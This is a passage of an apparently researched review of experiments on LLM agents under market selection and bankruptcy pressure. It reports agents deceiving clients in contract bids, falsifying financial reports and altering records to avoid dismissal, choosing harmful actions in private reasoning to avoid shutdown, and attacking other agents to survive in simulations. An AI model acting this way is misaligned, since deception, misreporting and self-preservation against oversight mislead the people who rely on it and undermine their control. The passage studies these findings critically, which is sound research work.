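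A third, neutral condition involved no money. Each round, altered copies of randomly chosen agents replaced two others, also chosen at random. The table shows averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 | Largest lineage's share of the final population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
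| Charges for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Charging for tokens roughly halved the amount that agents wrote. It also cut their accuracy to 10 per cent, although no rule rewarded errors.

Language models usually do long sums better when they write out the steps, which uses tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, those that wrote more were right more often, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was almost as strong in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so the relationship comes from the model, not from either market. In the token market, prompts that discouraged written working kept agents solvent for longer, but accuracy disappeared along with the working. One late prompt in that market called the agent "a silent calculator", while one in the other market told it to double-check its calculations.

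The agents could not have planned this, because nobody told them how the market paid or that they could go bankrupt, and they had no memory of earlier rounds. Survival acted only as a filter, as it did on Alchian's drivers.

### Separating selection from rewriting

If the model that rewrites the prompts tends to make instructions more careful, agents will become more accurate even when they leave the population at random. In the Price equation, this effect is part of the transmission term, not the selection term.

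The neutral condition measures the effect of rewriting. Accuracy there rose by 29 percentage points, which could be chance with only ten runs, but Pilgrim and colleagues cannot rule out that rewriting favours accuracy. If it does, rewriting may explain about half of the improvement in accuracy in the market with fines. Selection probably explains the rest, because accuracy in that market ended significantly higher than in the neutral condition. Token use in that market was not significantly higher than in the neutral condition. In the token market, selection moved both accuracy and token use in the opposite direction from rewriting.

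Through luck alone, about 13 of the 20 founders in the neutral condition had no descendants left by the end. The token market replaced about as many agents per round, but in eight of its ten runs, all the agents left at the end descended from a single founder.

### What these markets reward

An agent in the market with fines breaks even if it is right 80 per cent of the time. On average, agents there went from losing about 215 units a round to earning about 70. In the token market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens, and the average loss fell from about 209 units a round to about 60. The average agent there was still heading for bankruptcy after 25 rounds. The population stayed at 20 only because almost 50 newcomers arrived in a typical run, each bringing 1,000 units. Selection can therefore favour firms that merely lose money more slowly, as long as someone keeps funding new ones.

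The experiment cannot separate selection for survival from selection for earnings, because agents leave when they go bankrupt but the program uses earnings to choose which ones to copy. An agent that just covered its costs could last all 25 rounds without being copied. Nobody withdraws any money, so the conflict between profit and survival in Dutta and Radner's model cannot arise.

Pilgrim and colleagues used only one model and one kind of arithmetic, and adjusted some settings after a pilot. Their agents do not trade, set prices or communicate. In the token market, the buyer pays as much for a wrong answer as for a right one, which is realistic only where customers cannot or do not check the work. If a market imposed both charges at the same rates, the accurate agents from the last round would lose about 370 units a round and the terse ones about 510, so accuracy might survive.

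### Agents that pay one another

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built a population of agents that trade with each other. Each agent can do only part of a task, such as planning a solution or checking it, and agents bid for the right to take the next step. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The agent that acts when the task succeeds collects the reward.

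Suppose a planner wins the first turn on a maths problem by bidding 2, which goes to the house. A second agent bids 3 to carry out the plan and pays the planner. A third bids 4 to check the result, pays the second agent and collects a reward of 10. The planner and the second agent each gain 1, and the checker gains 6. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 4, and a checker that keeps paying for bad work will go bankrupt. The surviving agents therefore tend to be those that act when earlier steps have gone well.

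Agents also pay rent between tasks, and any agent whose wealth falls below zero leaves. Some newcomers get altered copies of a rich agent's prompt, while others get a bankrupt agent's prompt with its apparent faults corrected. The first time a newcomer is able to act, it bids slightly more than its rivals, which guarantees it at least one turn.

With agents based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on a set of maths problems from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent in the best run. The average across runs was 43.9 per cent, which is lower than the 51.9 per cent the same model scores when it works alone without restrictions.

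In a test of financial research, Qi and colleagues' system averaged 52.5 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for a single agent with every tool. Performance fell to 33.5 per cent when they stopped copying rich agents, and to 26 per cent when they stopped correcting bankrupt ones. Learning from failures seems to have mattered at least as much as copying successes. In Pilgrim's markets, by contrast, a bankrupt agent contributes nothing to its replacement.

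The population changed through selection in this experiment, but the designers chose the tasks, the rewards and the rent. When they raised the rent tenfold, average accuracy on the maths problems fell to 41.8 per cent. They also added an agent with access to every financial tool to see whether it would take over. It multiplied briefly, but its numbers then fell back to one while the specialists spread.

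### Copying a better-paid neighbour

A population can also change without any bankruptcies, as when Vega-Redondo's firms copy whichever did best. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 people who each used an AI assistant. Each user picked one of three models and told it either to look after the user or to consider the group. The models had written their strategies in advance as short computer programs, which then played one another.

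In one of the games, each player has one unit to keep or contribute. The game doubles all contributions and shares them equally among the players, including those who gave nothing. A contributor gets back half of their own contribution in a group of four but only about a thirtieth of it in a group of 64, where contributing means losing nearly the whole unit.

After four games, each user compares earnings with another user picked at random, and is more likely to switch to that user's model and attitude if the other earned more. A user who switches gets a new strategy of the same type, not the one that did well. The next table shows the population after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is the players' combined payoff on a scale from the worst possible total (0 per cent) to the best (100 per cent).

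| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared fund | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Small groups also help because some happen to consist entirely of group-minded users. These groups earn more, so outsiders copy their members. In Ireland's economy of many towns, comparison with firms elsewhere limited spite in much the same way. Large groups rarely consist of a single type, so selfish users nearly always have someone to exploit.

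Real users might stay with a familiar assistant or care about more than pay, so Willis and colleagues present their results as the directions of imitation's effects, not as forecasts.

### When an agent revises itself

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies learning by an individual agent, without selection from a population. Two agents compete for a contract. Each has a private description of its true skills and costs, but the client, played by another language model, sees only what the agents claim. After one session, an agent reviews what happened and rewrites its own instructions. An auditing model then compares the agent's claims with the truth.

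When the instructions did not mention deception, rewriting them raised GPT-5's rate of winning contracts from 6 to 48 per cent and the share of its turns that contained deception from 64 to 78 per cent. Before any rewriting, GPT-5's output contained at least one falsehood in 94 per cent of sessions, so competition increased deception that was already common.

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", but they do not test whether a few honest bidders could spread among deceptive ones. They asked some agents to revise their instructions in favour of honesty, and one of these, Gemini, won every contract. But the auditor counted more than five false claims per session from Gemini, more than from agents that had revised their instructions freely, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a truthful bidder would do.

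### When a designer trains the winner

In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and 20 simulated readers chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained each model further on the messages that most readers preferred. The researchers optimised the models, and no agent could go bankrupt.

Most of the harmful behaviours measured became more common. On social media, disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of one model's posts, an increase of 189 per cent, but fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent of the other's. Misrepresentation in sales pitches also stayed rare, at no more than 2.6 per cent. The gains in persuasion carried over to people, who preferred one trained model's product descriptions to its untrained version's in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons.

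A company that trained its models this way would be selecting for sales but could also produce misrepresentation, much as selection for brevity in the token market produced errors. Training can have this kind of side effect without any firm going bankrupt.

### Agents that know they can run out

Pilgrim's agents had no information about bankruptcy. Other researchers tell an agent that it can run out of resources and record what it does. This tests survival as an aim the agent may pursue, rather than as a filter that removes agents that fail.

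In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a grid modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of competition for food. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays still. The researchers told the agents that an agent without energy dies, and listed sharing, reproducing and killing other agents among the possible actions, but did not tell them to survive.

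In one test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials, and two Gemini models did so in half. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. The percentages are all multiples of a sixth, so there were probably only six trials per model. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" reduced GPT-4o's attack rate to 17 per cent, which suggests that the attacks did not come from a stable wish to survive.

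In another test, agents had to fetch treasure from the far side of a poisonous area. GPT-4o always followed the instruction when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it was poisonous. Three of the larger models kept going every time. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the drop in GPT-4o's compliance as self-preservation overriding the task. But an agent that dies on the way cannot collect the treasure, so stopping at the edge may also be a sensible response to the task.

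In other tests, some agents reproduced without being told to. But they all ran on the same model with the same instructions, so there was little inherited variation for selection to act on.

### The threat of dismissal

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents prepare a company's annual financial reports. Each agent knew it would be dismissed if the company kept losing money. The company made money for two years and lost it for the next three. Four models each did the job five times. Every agent reported the profitable years correctly, but 14 of the 20 reports for the last year showed a false profit. In nine of those cases, the agent also altered the original records.

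The instructions told the agents that their work might not be fully monitored, which made cheating easier to consider. The good and bad years also differed in more than the threat, because a company with healthy profits has no losses to hide. Comparing those years therefore does not show how often an agent would have hidden losses if its job had been secure.

Lu and colleagues also wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a model chooses between acting ethically and avoiding shutdown. They asked each model for a public line of thought, which users would see, and a private one, which would guide its actions. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 1 per cent of its public answers and 93 per cent of its private ones. However, asking for a hidden thought may lead the model to invent a sinister one. Claude Opus 4.1 chose the harmful option in only 3 per cent of its private answers, though it refused to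 answer about a third of the time.

In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the same job with and without the threat of elimination. The agents picked internet memes to post in online communities and earned points for the memes' popularity. Some memes were abusive or false, and the instructions warned that moderators might remove them. In the high-pressure version, an agent that missed a target could no longer take part. All ten models chose harmful memes more often under this pressure, by about 15 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's rate of choosing them, for example, rose from 39 to 61 per cent.

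The agents made this change in the first round, before they could have learned what earned points. It was also a mistake, because a harmful meme earned fewer points on average once the risk of removal was included. When the ten models competed in a tournament, the three that chose the fewest harmful memes took the top three places, and the two that chose the most came last. Although the threat of elimination made agents behave worse, selection on points would have favoured the ones that behaved better.

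Self-preservation may not explain the harmful choices. When Sakib and colleagues had three of the models advise a client instead of investing for themselves, the models chose harmful memes even more often, by 9 points. The models also chose harmful memes more often just after a removal than after a round without one (63 per cent compared with 35). Sakib and colleagues conclude that punishment does not deter the models, but the gap could also arise because agents that often post harmful memes are the most likely to have had a post removed.

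### Shops that lose their backers' money

All these markets were simulated, but Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small, real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with help from Andon Labs, which tests the safety of AI systems. According to Willison, the agent was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The shop lost money, partly because staff persuaded the agent to sell them tungsten cubes at a loss.

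For a second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and gave the agent better tools, including one that showed what each item had cost. It also made the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop opened branches in New York and London. By December 2025, it had mostly stopped having loss-making weeks.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable in spite of the chief executive.

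The shop improved because its designers kept changing it. In a market, the first phase's losses would have closed the shop, but its backers gave it a better manager and more equipment. People still stocked the shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals. Unless the shop paid for that work and for its computing, its reported profit overstates what it could have earned on its own.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna hired staff, but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that Luna also chooses the products and sets the prices.

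Accounts of whether the shop is profitable conflict. *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* (Pena, 2026) quotes Axel Backlund, one of the founders, as saying that the shop "is making a profit". KTVU reports that the founders thought the shop was unlikely to make a profit within three months. Early reports put its total revenue at about $2,000, which would cover little of the rent on a San Francisco shop.

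We would learn little about market selection from either outcome. In Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026), Backlund says the aim is to learn how AI models behave. The owners can learn this even if the shop loses money, so they have a reason to keep paying for it. If it lost $5,000 a month, the initial $100,000 alone would keep it open for 20 months, even if Luna managed it badly.

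A simulated business can end when its money runs out, as in Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, although Anthropic regards such tests as a limited guide to real shops. *EcoGym* (2026) includes a simulated freelance career that ends if the agent runs out of money or energy, or reaches its stress limit. The overall score rewards skill, energy and low stress as well as money, so the richest agent does not necessarily score highest.

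### Agents that pay for their own computing

An agent with no backer has to cover its own costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) calls an agent economically self-sustained if it controls its own funds and expects to take in at least as much as it spends over a period such as a day or a week. It pays to run the model, use outside tools, rent servers, make cryptocurrency payments and repeat failed attempts.

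An agent that exactly met this condition would still run out of money eventually, as would any firm with variable earnings that only breaks even on average. Suppose instead that an agent's expected surplus is $1 a day, with a standard deviation of $20. By Dutta and Radner's formula, its chance of never running out is about 22 per cent if it starts with $50 and about 92 per cent if it starts with $500. The initial funder therefore has a large effect on whether the agent survives, even if they never give it more money.

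*Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that an agent at this stage still depends on a particular server or account, so anyone who shuts that down can stop the agent, however much money it has.
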